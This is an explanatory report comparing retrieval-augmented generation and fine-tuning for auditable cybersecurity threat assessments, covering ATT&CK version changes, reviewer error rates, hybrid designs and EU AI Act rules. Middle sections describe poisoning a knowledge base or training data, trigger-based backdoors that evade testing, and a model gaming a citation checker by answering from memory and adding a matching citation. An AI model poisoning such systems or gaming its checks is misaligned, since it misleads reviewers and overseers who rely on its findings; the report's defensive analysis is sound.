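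Heavy workloads could reduce the benefit of training. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* notes that analysts who face constant low-value alerts start to skim by severity and rely on the tool's own scores. In one centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. Threat assessors should be less affected because they handle fewer cases and can spend longer on each. No published experiment seems to compare security reviewers who have the cited entries with those who don't. That comparison would be the most useful test for choosing between RAG and fine-tuning.

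### The errors that remain after review

Suppose a RAG system produces 100 findings, of which 15 are wrong. The reviewer opens the source for a share $o$ of them, chosen without knowing which are wrong, and catches a share $d$ of the errors among those. If the reviewer catches nothing without opening the source, the number of errors left is

$$15\,(1 - o\,d)$$

| Sources opened | 40% of errors detected | 80% detected | 95% detected |
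|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.4 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| 25% | 13.5 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| 65% | 11.1 | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| 100% | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

The example is invented, but its opening rates of 10%, 25% and 65% are close to those in the studies by Ding, Kim and Warren. Its detection rates of 40% and 80% are close to the estimates for Irons's participants with explanations and with passages, respectively. A reviewer who opens a quarter of the sources and catches 80% of the errors in them misses 12 of the 15. With training that raised detection to 95%, the reviewer would catch less than one more error, while opening every source at the 80% detection rate would catch nine more.

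If opening every source would take too long, the organisation can direct the reviewer to the most doubtful findings. Suppose an automatic checker flags 25 findings, including 12 of the 15 errors. A reviewer who opens only those 25 sources and detects 80% of the errors in them leaves about five errors instead of 12, for the same amount of reading. The checker has to be good, though, because a reviewer may treat the 75 unflagged findings as safe, and three of them are wrong.

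Source links don't help reviewers find omitted threats, because an omission has no link to open. If an assessment contains 15 errors and omits ten real threats, a reviewer who opens every source and catches 80% of the errors still misses three errors and all ten omissions. Well-cited findings may even make the assessment look complete.

### When the slower check is better

A fine-tuned model may give the reviewer only a pair of codes, with no pointers to other entries that might fit better. A thorough reviewer therefore has to redo the analysis from the knowledge base, which takes longer but can uncover omissions.

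Suppose the 100 findings cover 50 systems, and the reviewer analyses each system from scratch, then compares the results with the model's. The reviewer again catches 80% of the 15 wrong findings and also discovers 70% of the ten missing threats. That leaves six errors, three of each kind, compared with 13 after the link check. At 33 seconds per finding, as in the test by Irons and colleagues, opening every source would take 55 minutes. At three minutes per system, roughly the pace of the human experts in *Beyond Words*, redoing the analysis would take two and a half hours. Full assessments with ratings and countermeasures would take much longer either way, but finding seven more threats could easily justify the extra time spent redoing the analysis.

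The calculation depends on the reviewer doing the analysis, which fine-tuning doesn't ensure. Kim's participants accepted 78% of the wrong answers that came with no sources or explanation. A tired reviewer may approve "M4 through V7" because it sounds right, and so check less than someone who glanced at the entry. To prevent this, the organisation could hide the model's answer until the reviewer has submitted their own.

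The same procedure works with RAG, so it isn't an advantage of fine-tuning. RAG also gives reviewers the option of a quicker check, for which fine-tuned models have no good equivalent.

Independent analysis is slower, but it is the better choice when a missed threat would do great harm, when there are few systems to assess, and when the knowledge base is short enough to go through entry by entry. It also suits judgements with more than one defensible answer, such as a feasibility rating, where a link to the rule may make the model's choice look more settled than it is. ATT&CK has 706 techniques and sub-techniques for enterprise systems, so nobody could consider every entry for every system. A reviewer using ATT&CK would do better to check the cited entries for all systems and save independent analysis for those where an omission would do the most harm.

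## What happens when the knowledge base changes or is corrupted?

Checking a finding against the knowledge base only works if the reviewer has the right text. MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year, and Bergeron and Robbins (2025) warn in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* that tools tied to an older version go out of date. Someone may also alter an entry by mistake or on purpose. A RAG system uses the new text as soon as it enters the index, which makes the system quick to update and easy to corrupt. A fine-tuned model stays the same until someone retrains it.

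### What one release changed

MITRE released version 19 of ATT&CK on 28 April 2026, and it changed more entries than the totals show. The enterprise catalogue went from 216 techniques to 222, and the number of sub-techniques stayed at 475. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques: Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists 17 withdrawn entries, each with a replacement. For the total to rise by six, MITRE must have added 23. Fifteen of those replace the withdrawn entries, and eight are new, including one on hiding malicious text in invisible characters.

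MITRE calls an entry "revoked" if another replaces it and "deprecated" if nothing does. Deprecated entries can return. Version 20, released in October, restored a technique for attacking mobile phones that had last appeared in version 11.

In the biggest change in version 19, MITRE split Defense Evasion, a tactic that had covered both hiding from security tools and disabling them, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Stealth kept the old code, TA0005. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of the company's security software, warns that a search for TA0005 can now return both old alerts about Defense Evasion and new ones about Stealth. A code without a version number can therefore be ambiguous even if it is still valid.

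### Updating each system

Suppose a threat assessment from January 2026 included the finding that an attacker who controls a hospital's server could switch off its antivirus software. MITRE then listed this technique as T1562.001, "Disable or Modify Tools", under the Defense Evasion tactic. In version 19, MITRE merged that entry with two related ones into T1685, which has the same name but falls under the Defense Impairment tactic.

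To update a RAG system, the organisation deletes the three old entries from the index, adds T1685 and labels it with the version number. The software computes new vectors only for entries whose text has changed, unless the organisation also changes the embedding model. The system can cite T1685 the same day.

If the old entries stay in the index, the retriever may return T1562.001 and T1685 together, because they describe nearly the same thing. The model may also write the old code from memory. A program that checks every code against the current list would catch T1562.001 but miss an outdated use of TA0005.

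Fine-tuning needs more work, and the amount depends on the kind of change:

| Change in version 19 | Example | Work on the training examples |
|---|---|---|
| One entry replaces another | Email Spoofing is now T1684.002 | A program swaps the codes |
| Several entries merge | Three entries became T1685 | A program swaps the codes |
| One entry splits | Defense Evasion became two tactics | Someone decides each doubtful case |
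| MITRE adds an entry | Social Engineering, T1684 | Someone relabels old cases or writes new ones |

The splits are the hardest to automate. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, a vendor's blog post, gives the example of T1211, which covered exploiting a software flaw to get past defences. MITRE renamed it "Exploitation for Stealth" and created T1687 for attackers who exploit a flaw to break the defences. An old case labelled T1211 could now belong under either code, and only someone who knows what the attacker was trying to do can choose the right one.

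After correcting the examples, the organisation retrains the model and runs a regression test, which checks whether the update broke anything that used to work. Suppose it has 200 past scenarios, and the release changed the right answer for 20 of them. The old model gets those 20 wrong and the other 180 right, for an accuracy of 90%. The retrained model gets 18 of the 20 right but makes nine new errors among the 180. Its overall accuracy rises to 94.5%, which can hide the new errors, so the organisation should look at the two groups separately.

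A RAG system needs a regression test too, because a new entry can push another out of the top $k$. But its weights haven't changed, so the organisation can rerun the retriever on every past scenario and concentrate on those for which it now returns different text. Retraining a fine-tuned model can change any answer, so its test has to cover every past scenario.

### Reconstructing last year's assessment

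Suppose an auditor opens the hospital finding in December 2026. The current ATT&CK site lists T1562.001 as revoked and defines TA0005 as hiding and appearing normal, which poorly describes switching off antivirus software, so the finding looks wrong even though it was right when the model made it.

MITRE's *Version History* preserves old versions of the site with their dates. It shows that version 18.1 was in force until 27 April 2026, so the auditor can open that version and check the finding against it. The number after the point matters because MITRE also publishes small corrections, so "version 19" could mean 19.0, 19.1 or 19.2. An organisation whose standard isn't public has to keep every old version itself.

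If the RAG system saved its prompts, the auditor doesn't need an archived copy of the knowledge base to see what text the model received. The auditor needs the old retriever, index and language model only for a full rerun.

With a fine-tuned model, the auditor has to work out which version of ATT&CK an answer is based on, and it may be based on several. An archive of five years of assessments would span about ten major releases, and the model would have learned from all ten unless someone converted the old codes before training. The auditor can still look up T1562.001 in version 18.1, but can't show that the model was applying that version's definition. To rerun the assessment, the auditor needs the fine-tuned weights, since retraining may not reproduce them.

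Hosted models make reruns harder for both approaches. Many providers give a model a general name, which they can later point to a newer version, and a dated name, which refers to one fixed version. If the log contains only the general name, the auditor may not be able to tell which version gave the answer. Even with the dated name, the auditor can't rerun the model once the provider has withdrawn that version, as OpenAI will do with GPT-4.1.

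The auditor could instead send the saved RAG prompt to the provider's current model. If its output also includes T1562.001, the finding gains some support, as it would from a second opinion. If it doesn't, the auditor learns that the two models disagree but little about why the first one answered as it did.

### How far can false entries shift the answers?

An accident can corrupt a knowledge base as badly as an attack can. Suppose a clerk pastes the wrong line into the index's copy of V7, or an intruder rewrites it, so that the entry limits V7 to software from outside suppliers. An in-house team built the single sign-on application, so in either case a model that follows the entry will drop V7 and fail to report a real weakness.

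The edit test for faithfulness used the same change, and a system passed that test by dropping V7. An organisation that wants a model to follow its standard closely must accept that the model will follow a false entry just as closely. A model that often resists wrong documents, as Claude Opus did in the ClashEval experiment, would give some protection.

Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta (2025), in *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework*, tested the effect of corrupting the knowledge base in a system for networks of connected devices such as cameras and sensors. A conventional program first identified the type of attack from network traffic. The retriever then fetched a description of that attack and details of the threatened device, and ChatGPT-5 Thinking explained the traffic and suggested countermeasures. The researchers changed some of the words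 in the attack descriptions and compared the answers before and after the change.

The average score fell by between 0.6 and 1.2 points out of 10, depending on the traffic dataset and the grader. In one case, changing five words turned a description of "port scanning" into "interface scanning". The model still detected the unusual traffic, but it no longer linked it clearly to port scanning or recommended a tool for detecting such scans. The researchers' score for that answer fell from 10 to 8.

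The effect is modest, and the design probably limited it. The prompt still contained the correct name of the attack from the first program, so the model had little reason to misidentify it. But Ikbarieh and colleagues altered the whole set of descriptions, so the result doesn't show what a few false entries would do. They also did the human grading themselves and report no control in which they reworded the descriptions harmlessly. Some of the drop could come from chance or from rewording of any kind.

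PoisonedRAG, an earlier study that Ikbarieh and colleagues cite, reports a much stronger result. Its attack succeeded 90% of the time after adding only five false texts to a knowledge base of millions. So few can be enough because the model receives only the top $k$ entries. With $k = 3$, one false entry among them is a third of what the model receives, however large the knowledge base is. A false text matters if it gets into that group and is persuasive once there. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe these as the two conditions for such an attack, and note that the attack requires no access to the model's weights.

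The 90% applies to questions the attacker had chosen in advance, so five texts wouldn't corrupt every answer. But *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 of 64 attack studies had broader targets, such as a whole family of future questions. Only two of 56 defence studies dealt with such targets.

Their survey also shows a gap in defences where text enters the knowledge base. Forty-two of the attacks started there, but only four of the defences acted there. Most defences act later, by filtering what the retriever returns or limiting its effect on the answer. They often assume that false text looks unusual, so a fluent entry that resembles its neighbours may pass. Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, likewise found that threats were concentrated where documents enter the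 system.

These counts measure what researchers have studied, and they probably make a fixed knowledge base look more exposed than it is. Much of the research concerns collections that take in documents from many sources. A national table has one publisher and rarely changes, so the organisation can let very few people edit it and require a second person to approve each change. It can also store a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code computed from the text that will almost certainly differ if anyone changes a single character. These controls are too well established to appear in a survey of RAG research. The protection disappears if the same index also accepts incident reports or web pages.

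### False lessons in the weights

Training data can also be corrupted. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a small number of poisoned documents can be enough to corrupt a model during training, and that this number stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. If so, a large collection gives little protection, because the share of documents that must be poisoned shrinks as the collection grows.

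The finding doesn't show how many false assessments would train a model to overlook V7. It is relevant to both RAG and fine-tuning, because both usually start from a model that someone else trained on a vast amount of text. The retriever also has weights, and Xu and colleagues list attacks that tamper with them during training. RAG therefore gives attackers the knowledge base as a target in addition to the weights.

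Fine-tuning adds another way to corrupt the system, through the archive of past assessments. People can read an archive the size of the Italian one, with 648 training examples, in full before training. After training, nobody can change the model's judgement by editing a document, which is an advantage over RAG if the organisation keeps the weights secure.

### Finding and repairing the damage

Suppose an organisation discovers that its index contained the false version of V7 for a month, during which its RAG system made 500 assessments. The organisation restores the entry and searches its logs for the false text. If the system retrieved that text for 40 assessments, the organisation needs to review those 40.

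The logs don't show all the damage, though. The false wording may have been less similar to some scenarios than the true wording, so the retriever may have wrongly left V7 out. The organisation should therefore rerun the search for all 500 scenarios with the restored entry, which takes little compute because the language model doesn't have to write anything. If V7 now appears for six more scenarios, the total to review is 46.

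Now suppose the 500 assessments came from a fine-tuned model, and 20 of its training examples wrongly cleared untested in-house software. There is no retrieved text to search for, so someone has to notice that the model reports V7 too rarely for in-house systems, then look for the cause in the archive, perhaps using influence tracing. Correcting the 20 examples doesn't change the model's weights, so the organisation has to retrain, preferably from the original base model, and repeat the regression test.

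It also has to decide which of the 500 assessments to review. It could run the old and repaired models on all of them and compare the answers, but retraining also changes some answers unrelated to the false lesson, so a changed answer wouldn't prove that the false lesson had affected the original assessment.

Testing a model's behaviour is especially unreliable if the error depends on a trigger, a word or phrase that sets off the wrong answer, because the model can pass every test that doesn't contain the trigger. If the error came from the base model's original training, the organisation can't remove the documents it came from. Further training on correct examples may suppress the error only in situations like those examples. Replacing the base model is safer, though the new one may have faults of its own.

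RAG is much easier to repair, but only after someone has noticed the false entry, and the citation does not show that the entry is false. An assessment can have all four properties of auditability and still be wrong. If an outside supplier delivered an application without tests, the corrupted entry still covers it, so the finding is right and the citation is sound. For the in-house application, however, a model might wrongly write "V7 does not apply, because the software is not from an outside supplier" and cite the same entry. That statement has provenance, and the entry supports it. The citation is faithful, since the entry determined the judgement, and the result is reproducible for as long as the entry stays in the index.

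An automatic citation checker would approve the statement because it uses the same false text. A careful reviewer would also approve it if their screen showed the entry from the index. To catch the error, the reviewer has to see V7 in a separate copy of the official standard that the people and programs maintaining the index can't change.

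## Can the two approaches be combined without losing the sources?

An organisation with a standard and an archive of past assessments may want to use both approaches. It could fine-tune a model on the archive to teach it how the organisation's experts work, and retrieve entries from the standard so that each finding has a source. This can work, but fine-tuning can make a model less likely to use the retrieved entries. The safer designs use past cases to suggest findings, require each finding to cite evidence from the current case, and enforce that rule with ordinary code.

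### Background knowledge and evidence about the case

The entry for V7 defines untested software, but only the scenario can show that nobody tested the log-in application. *MEvince*, which matches malware reports to ATT&CK techniques, makes the same distinction. It treats a retrieved technique description as background knowledge that explains the technique, and only the report as evidence that the malware used it.

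Models often confuse what a report states with what is merely plausible. In one test, a system that builds a graph of facts from a report had to list the techniques of a worm based on malware called njRAT. It included spearphishing attachment, a malicious file sent in a targeted email, although the report stated that the file's route into the system was unknown. The guess was plausible because spearphishing is a common route.

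Ordinary RAG can make this worse. On the same report, which had 21 labelled techniques, GPT-4o found five without retrieval and raised three false alarms. With RAG it found three exact matches and raised 12 false alarms, though it identified more of the right broader techniques. The model seemed to accept candidates because the retriever had returned them.

The full test covered 55 reports with about nine labelled techniques each:

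| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o with RAG | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fine-tuned on other data | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fine-tuned on 555 similar reports | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| MEvince | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| MEvince with a memory of the 555 reports | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

RAG and fine-tuning had almost the same F1. RAG found more of the real techniques, but about four in five of its findings were wrong. The model fine-tuned on other data was right more often but missed about three-quarters of the techniques. The two methods ran on different base models, so the table can't show which is better in general. Each figure is an average over reports, so F1 isn't exactly the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

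### Making each finding cite the case

MEvince uses GPT-4o without fine-tuning and adds rules about what counts as evidence. It works in four steps, which the researchers illustrate with a report on malware called Reaver:

1. **Record observations.** The model lists what each part of the report describes and links each observation to its passage. It also labels the observation's status, such as observed behaviour, background, defensive advice or speculation. For Reaver, observation U5 is that the malware decrypted an embedded file, with the status "observed".
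2. **Find candidates.** A program compares the observations with profiles of 651 ATT&CK techniques and sub-techniques. It adds techniques that are easy to confuse with the best matches.
3. **Decide.** The model accepts, rejects or abstains on the main candidates and cites observations for its decision. It accepted T1140, which covers decoding hidden files, and cited U5. It rejected T1057, process discovery, because that part of the report didn't describe the malware looking for running programs.
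4. **Check.** Another program confirms that the cited observations exist and meet the technique's requirements. Background, advice and speculation aren't enough by themselves. If the model accepted a technique without a valid citation, the program changes the decision to "abstain".

A reviewer can trace T1140 back to U5 and from there to the sentence in the report. In the single sign-on case, the same method would link V7 to the statement that nobody tested the application. A sentence advising the team to test its software would be treated only as advice.

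MEvince's F1 was 0.06 higher than RAG's on the same model, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.11. The improvement is real but modest, and it may be slightly inflated because the researchers used these 55 reports while designing the system. MEvince also requires more computing, using about 41,000 tokens on a report of median length, compared with about 25,000 for RAG.

The final check improved accuracy only slightly, raising F1 from 0.306 to 0.310. It removed 25 wrong findings and three right ones, but most of the wrong findings passed.

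A report on Medusa ransomware described data theft without naming any protocol, but the model accepted a technique for sending stolen data over an alternative protocol. The program correctly rejected the finding, but only because the technique had a low retrieval score and matched none of the concepts in its profile. If the retriever had scored it higher, the same unsupported finding might have passed.

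The researchers also audited all 438 findings that MEvince accepted. Each had a supporting claim, at least one citation that led to recorded evidence, and text for a reviewer to read. Provenance was therefore complete, but on average only 38% of a report's accepted findings matched the labels. Some of the others may have been right, because the labels come from ATT&CK's own records, which don't list everything a report describes. The researchers didn't ask experts whether the cited passages were sufficient, so the audit doesn't measure how well those passages support the findings.

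MEvince's candidate lists contained only 65% of the labelled techniques. The model could propose others, but it had no prompt to consider them.

The optional memory is a promising way to use an archive, and it stores examples of evidence from past reports without changing the model's weights. When new evidence resembles a stored example, the software can add that example's technique to the list of candidates the model must judge. For example, the Reaver report described malware placing a shortcut in a startup folder. MEvince had retrieved the right technique, T1547.009, but left it off the list. Similar examples from past reports caused the software to add it, and the model then accepted it with a citation to the Reaver report itself.

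The past cases therefore suggested the finding but didn't count as evidence for it. An organisation could use its old assessments in the same way, to put V7 on the list for an application that resembles earlier ones. The gain was small, from 0.310 to 0.316, but a reviewer can see which stored examples caused the change. This is very hard to do when the examples have altered a model's weights.

### Fine-tuning a model to use retrieved text

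Another way to combine the methods is to train the model on the task it will perform, with retrieved passages already in the prompt. RAFT, a 2024 method, is the best-known example. Bolton, Sheikhfathollahi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Document Retrieval Augmented Fine-Tuning (DRAFT) for safety-critical software assessments* that RAFT's training examples mix relevant passages with irrelevant ones, called distractors. The example answers include step-by-step reasoning and quote the relevant passages word for word, so the model learns to ignore the distractors and show its source.

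RAFT also tested leaving the relevant passage out of some training examples while keeping the right answer. This teaches the model to answer from its weights, which may improve accuracy but is unsuitable for a system whose findings must come from a standard.

Bolton and colleagues adapted the method for assessors who check whether railway software meets a safety standard. Their software retrieves passages from both the standard and the project's documents. An earlier version without fine-tuning sometimes treated text from the standard as the project's own documentation. That is a serious error in an audit, because a requirement to test software isn't evidence that the developers tested it.

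To build the training set, the researchers turned the standard's requirements into questions about whether a project's documents contain the required evidence. They added some questions from internal guidance, which brought the total to 577. The material came from 13 real projects, 11 of which were used for training. GPT-4o wrote the answers from the relevant passages, and the researchers then added distractors. The final set had 3,422 examples.

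Safety assessors checked about 10% of these examples. They changed about 30% of the answers they checked and made major changes to about 5%. The researchers considered this good enough and left the rest unchanged. If the unchecked answers were of the same quality, the model was trained on about 150 that needed major correction.

An assessor who didn't know which model had written each answer then rated the answers to 56 new questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 6.50 for GPT-4o-mini and 6.98 for the fine-tuned version. Bolton and colleagues don't report how much the ratings varied. If the difference between the two ratings of a question had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.27, so a gain of 0.48 could plausibly be chance. The abstract of their journal version, published in January 2026, reports an improvement but doesn't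 give its size.

The changes in behaviour may matter more than the score. The fine-tuned model stopped discussing irrelevant documents, but when the documentation was incomplete it sometimes avoided making reasonable assumptions, which an auditor may prefer.

A reviewer sees the reasoning, quotations from the project's documents, and a summary. The quotations are evidence about the case, and a simple program can check that they are genuine. However, Bolton and colleagues instructed GPT-4o not to mention the passages from the standard directly when it wrote the training answers. The reviewer can often recover the requirement from the question, but not necessarily the other clauses that affected the answer. Bolton and colleagues also hoped that the trained model would memorise the standard, which would make it harder to tell whether an answer came from the current text. An organisation that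 copies this design should also require a quotation from the standard.

### Giving each method a different job

DefenseWeaver, a system for assessing vehicle components, uses fine-tuning to identify attacks and retrieval to rate them. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it builds attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attacker's goal into steps. Some steps are alternatives, and others must all succeed.

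The researchers fine-tuned the part of the software that proposes attack steps on more than 1,000 branches of expert-made attack trees, from 116 threat scenarios. They didn't use retrieval there because it could bring in examples from the wrong system, such as steps for the QNX operating system in an analysis of Linux. To rate the steps, the software retrieves similar ones from about 5,000 past scores and adds them to the prompt.

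The reviewer sees the tree and its feasibility ratings, and can change any of them. The model also has to explain each score briefly. Fixed rules then combine the scores, making a path as hard as its hardest step and a scenario as feasible as its easiest path, so a reviewer can recalculate the result. The description of the interface doesn't mention showing the past cases behind a score, but the software already has them, so adding them to the record should be easy.

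The attack steps have no such sources because the model produces them from its weights, but many contain facts that a reviewer can check. For one car, DefenseWeaver proposed exploiting a known flaw in version 1.1.0a of OpenSSL, software for secure communication. For a second car, which had a newer version without the flaw but exposed a debugging port, it proposed a different attack. A reviewer can look up the version in the car's configuration and the flaw in a public database, without knowing which training example led to the suggestion.

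Yang and colleagues report that penetration tests confirmed 11 attack paths in four vehicles. But two of the 11 were partial successes at best, because the testers connected to a debugging port but couldn't read the software, which was protected.

Seven experts also scored DefenseWeaver's trees and trees drawn by people on a scale from 1 to 4. DefenseWeaver's trees averaged 2.73 for novelty, compared with 1.33 for the human trees, and 3.71 for how well they matched the actual system, compared with 2.58. The same experts had drawn the human trees, though none scored their own. The study didn't test DefenseWeaver without fine-tuning or without retrieval, so it can't show how much either contributed.

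### When the model ignores the entries

The main danger of combining the methods is that a fine-tuned model may receive the right entry, cite it, and still answer from its weights.

Pellegrini's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *Studying RAG architectures and Fine-Tuned LLMs for The Energy Trading Regulations Domain*, reports signs of this problem. Five open models answered 144 questions about Italian energy rules, half of them about documents missing from the knowledge base. The prompt told the models to refuse when the retrieved text didn't contain the answer. With RAG alone, they refused nearly half the time. After fine-tuning, they tended to answer anyway, and their average robustness score fell from 7.97 to 5.16.

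Another language model assigned that score, based partly on how consistent five answers to the same question were. Identical refusals count as consistent, so a model that refuses less may lose points even if its answers are good. Pellegrini also gives refusal counts only for models without fine-tuning, and ran the two setups on different computer systems. The thesis is a useful warning, but it doesn't show how often the fine-tuned models ignored the documents.

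Its explanation is plausible, however. The training set was mostly questions with answers, so the models had few chances to learn when to refuse. An archive of past assessments may have the same flaw if it contains only finished findings.

*Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence from several families of models fine-tuned to follow instructions. At first the models relied more on the text in the prompt, as expected. With further training they relied on it less, even as their scores on standard tests kept rising. An organisation that monitored only accuracy could therefore miss the change.

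Goyal and colleagues trace the decline to training examples in which the supplied text repeats what the model already knows. Early in training, the examples that require reading the text have a high loss, so they train the model to use it. Once the model has learned those, it can reduce the remaining loss by using its own knowledge on the rest. The decline persisted when the researchers removed facts that appeared in both the training and test data, so the models hadn't just memorised the test answers.

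ATT&CK is especially likely to cause this because models already know much of it. If a model already gives the right technique a high probability, reading the entry can reduce the loss only slightly. The secret Italian standard should be safer at first, because the model has to read the entry to learn what V7 means. But the table is short, and the model may memorise the codes after several passes through the archive. One remedy to test is renumbering the entries at random in every training example, so that memorised codes don't help.

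*On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's use of supplied text. *ChipLingo* (2026) describes a model trained on chip design that tended to ignore retrieved documents and could be less accurate with the correct document than with none. Training on chip design is closer to an organisation's situation than general instruction training is, though it still isn't threat assessment.

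The effect isn't inevitable. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a test that put the retrieved documents into the model's weights as well as its prompt. On questions with deliberately altered facts, this combination followed the documents more closely than either method alone. The weights and the prompt contained the same facts, so they reinforced each other. They would conflict if an organisation trained a model on version 18 of ATT&CK and then supplied entries from version 19. A combined system therefore needs the edit test for reliance on sources after every retraining and major knowledge-base update.

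### Training the model to cite or abstain

One training remedy is to alter facts in the supplied text so that the model can't answer from memory. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes 99,094 such examples, built by replacing names in passages with other names of the same type. A security team could do the same by changing the conditions in V7 and adjusting the right answer to match. It would have to keep some altered entries out of the training set so that it could test the model on them later.

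Training on general examples may not be enough to make a model rely on the supplied text in threat assessments. Goyal and colleagues found that training on altered facts improved this reliance only for tasks similar to the training examples. A model that learned to accept a changed name in an encyclopaedia article might still ignore a changed rule in a security standard.

Training can also teach a model to abstain when a passage doesn't contain the answer. *DisentQA* (2022) combined passages containing altered facts with examples of unanswerable questions. Adding the unanswerable examples raised accuracy on altered passages by about 5 points, to 85%. ChipLingo's remedy also includes irrelevant passages, but it trains the model to answer from its own knowledge instead. That suits a general assistant, but a model that must follow a fixed standard should abstain.

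With reward-based training, the organisation has to decide how bad a wrong finding is. Suppose a right finding earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong finding loses $c$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains from answering only if

$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 4$, the model should answer only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right. With $c = 0$, it should always answer. In a threat assessment, an abstention has to go to a person, because treating it as "no threat" would cause threats to be missed.

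Rewarding correct citations is harder because a checker has to score them, and a model can learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses. Even a checker that always correctly detected whether an entry supports an answer would reward a model for answering from memory and then adding a matching citation. The training would therefore also have to reward the model for changing its judgement when the entry changes.

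Training a model to rely more closely on supplied text can also damage its other abilities. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that such training made a small model more faithful to the text but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%. A threat-assessment model with that problem might use V7 properly but depart from the required layout or leave out the countermeasures.

### Checking the rules with ordinary code

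A program outside the model can't improve the model's judgement, but it can apply a rule to every answer. It could run these checks on the single sign-on assessment:

| Rule | What it catches | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every code exists in the current standard | An invented code, such as V43 | V8 used in place of V7 |
| Every finding cites an entry that the model received | A code recalled from memory without its entry | An entry that had no effect on the judgement |
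| Every finding quotes the scenario exactly | An invented fact about the application | A genuine quotation that proves too little |
| The best entry reaches a minimum similarity score | Some questions outside the standard | An irrelevant entry with similar wording |

Pellegrini recommends the last rule, under which the software refuses before the model can answer. The model can still hallucinate on questions the documents can't answer, because an irrelevant entry can resemble the question, so the thesis goes too far in suggesting that the rule guarantees no hallucinations in such cases. The rule can also block correct findings. In the earlier example, M4 had an invented similarity of 0.31, so a minimum of 0.5 for each entry would remove a threat that the experts had found.

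The other three rules are safer because a program can establish the facts they check. They are also easier to audit and update than training, because a new release of the standard requires only a new list of valid codes.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 findings, of which 100 have no valid citation and 80 others cite a real passage that doesn't support them. Training might reduce the first group to 20 and the second to 50. A program could then catch all 20 findings without a valid citation, but it would pass the 50 unsupported ones. Training is therefore most useful for reducing the errors that code can't detect, and code should make the final check for those it can.

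When a finding fails a check, the program should send it to the reviewer with the reason it failed instead of deleting it. MEvince records what evidence is missing when it abstains. For the log-in application, such a record might show that V7 could apply but the scenario doesn't mention whether anyone tested the software. The reviewer could then ask the programmers.

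## How can an organisation test whether its assessments are auditable?

Ordinary code can confirm that a finding cites a real entry, but the organisation also has to test whether its whole process, including its reviewers, catches wrong judgements. It has to design most of the test itself because outside rules give only partial guidance. Most of them call for records and human oversight, but few call for a source behind each judgement, and none excludes RAG or fine-tuning by name.

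### What do outside rules require?

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it doesn't require the log to name a source for each judgement. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a watch list, where logs must identify the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A threat-assessment log could usefully include the same kinds of information.

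The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires enough transparency for an organisation to interpret a system's output. The system's instructions must state its accuracy, but must describe its ability to explain an output only "where applicable". A fine-tuned model that returns only codes could probably comply if its instructions explained the codes and the model's known weaknesses.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, human overseers must be able to interpret, disregard and override the output, and to remain aware of automation bias. In a legal analysis, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe this as a duty on providers to enable awareness. But a reviewer can be aware of the bias and still approve V8 where V7 was right, so the organisation should also measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

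These articles probably don't cover most threat-assessment tools. In critical infrastructure, an AI system is high-risk only if it is a safety component, meaning it directly protects people, property or the infrastructure from physical harm. *Recital 55*, a note to the Act which DATUREX reproduces, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. In the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a tool that watches electricity networks for cyberattacks is not high-risk, but one that detects anomalies to support decisions about power loads or shutdowns is. A tool that assesses threats to a log-in application is much more like the cyberattack monitor.

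The examples come from draft guidelines, so the boundary could still change. Under the draft, the operator must also be officially designated a "critical entity", according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. An AI tool inside a regulated product, such as a train, could be high-risk under a separate provision. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and this exemption may cover some of the Italian company's work.

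As of December 2026, Articles 12 to 14 don't yet apply. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes an amendment that moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. McCann FitzGerald notes that systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. It isn't clear whether retraining a model on a new version of a standard counts as a significant design change.

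Companies also lack most of the technical standards that explain how to comply. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updates.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, as Breier and Hou describe it, a car maker may avoid, reduce, share or retain a risk. If it shares the risk, or retains it on the basis of assumptions, it must record its rationale as a "cybersecurity claim". In that claim the company explains its own decision, which could follow a finding from either a retrieval-augmented or a fine-tuned model.

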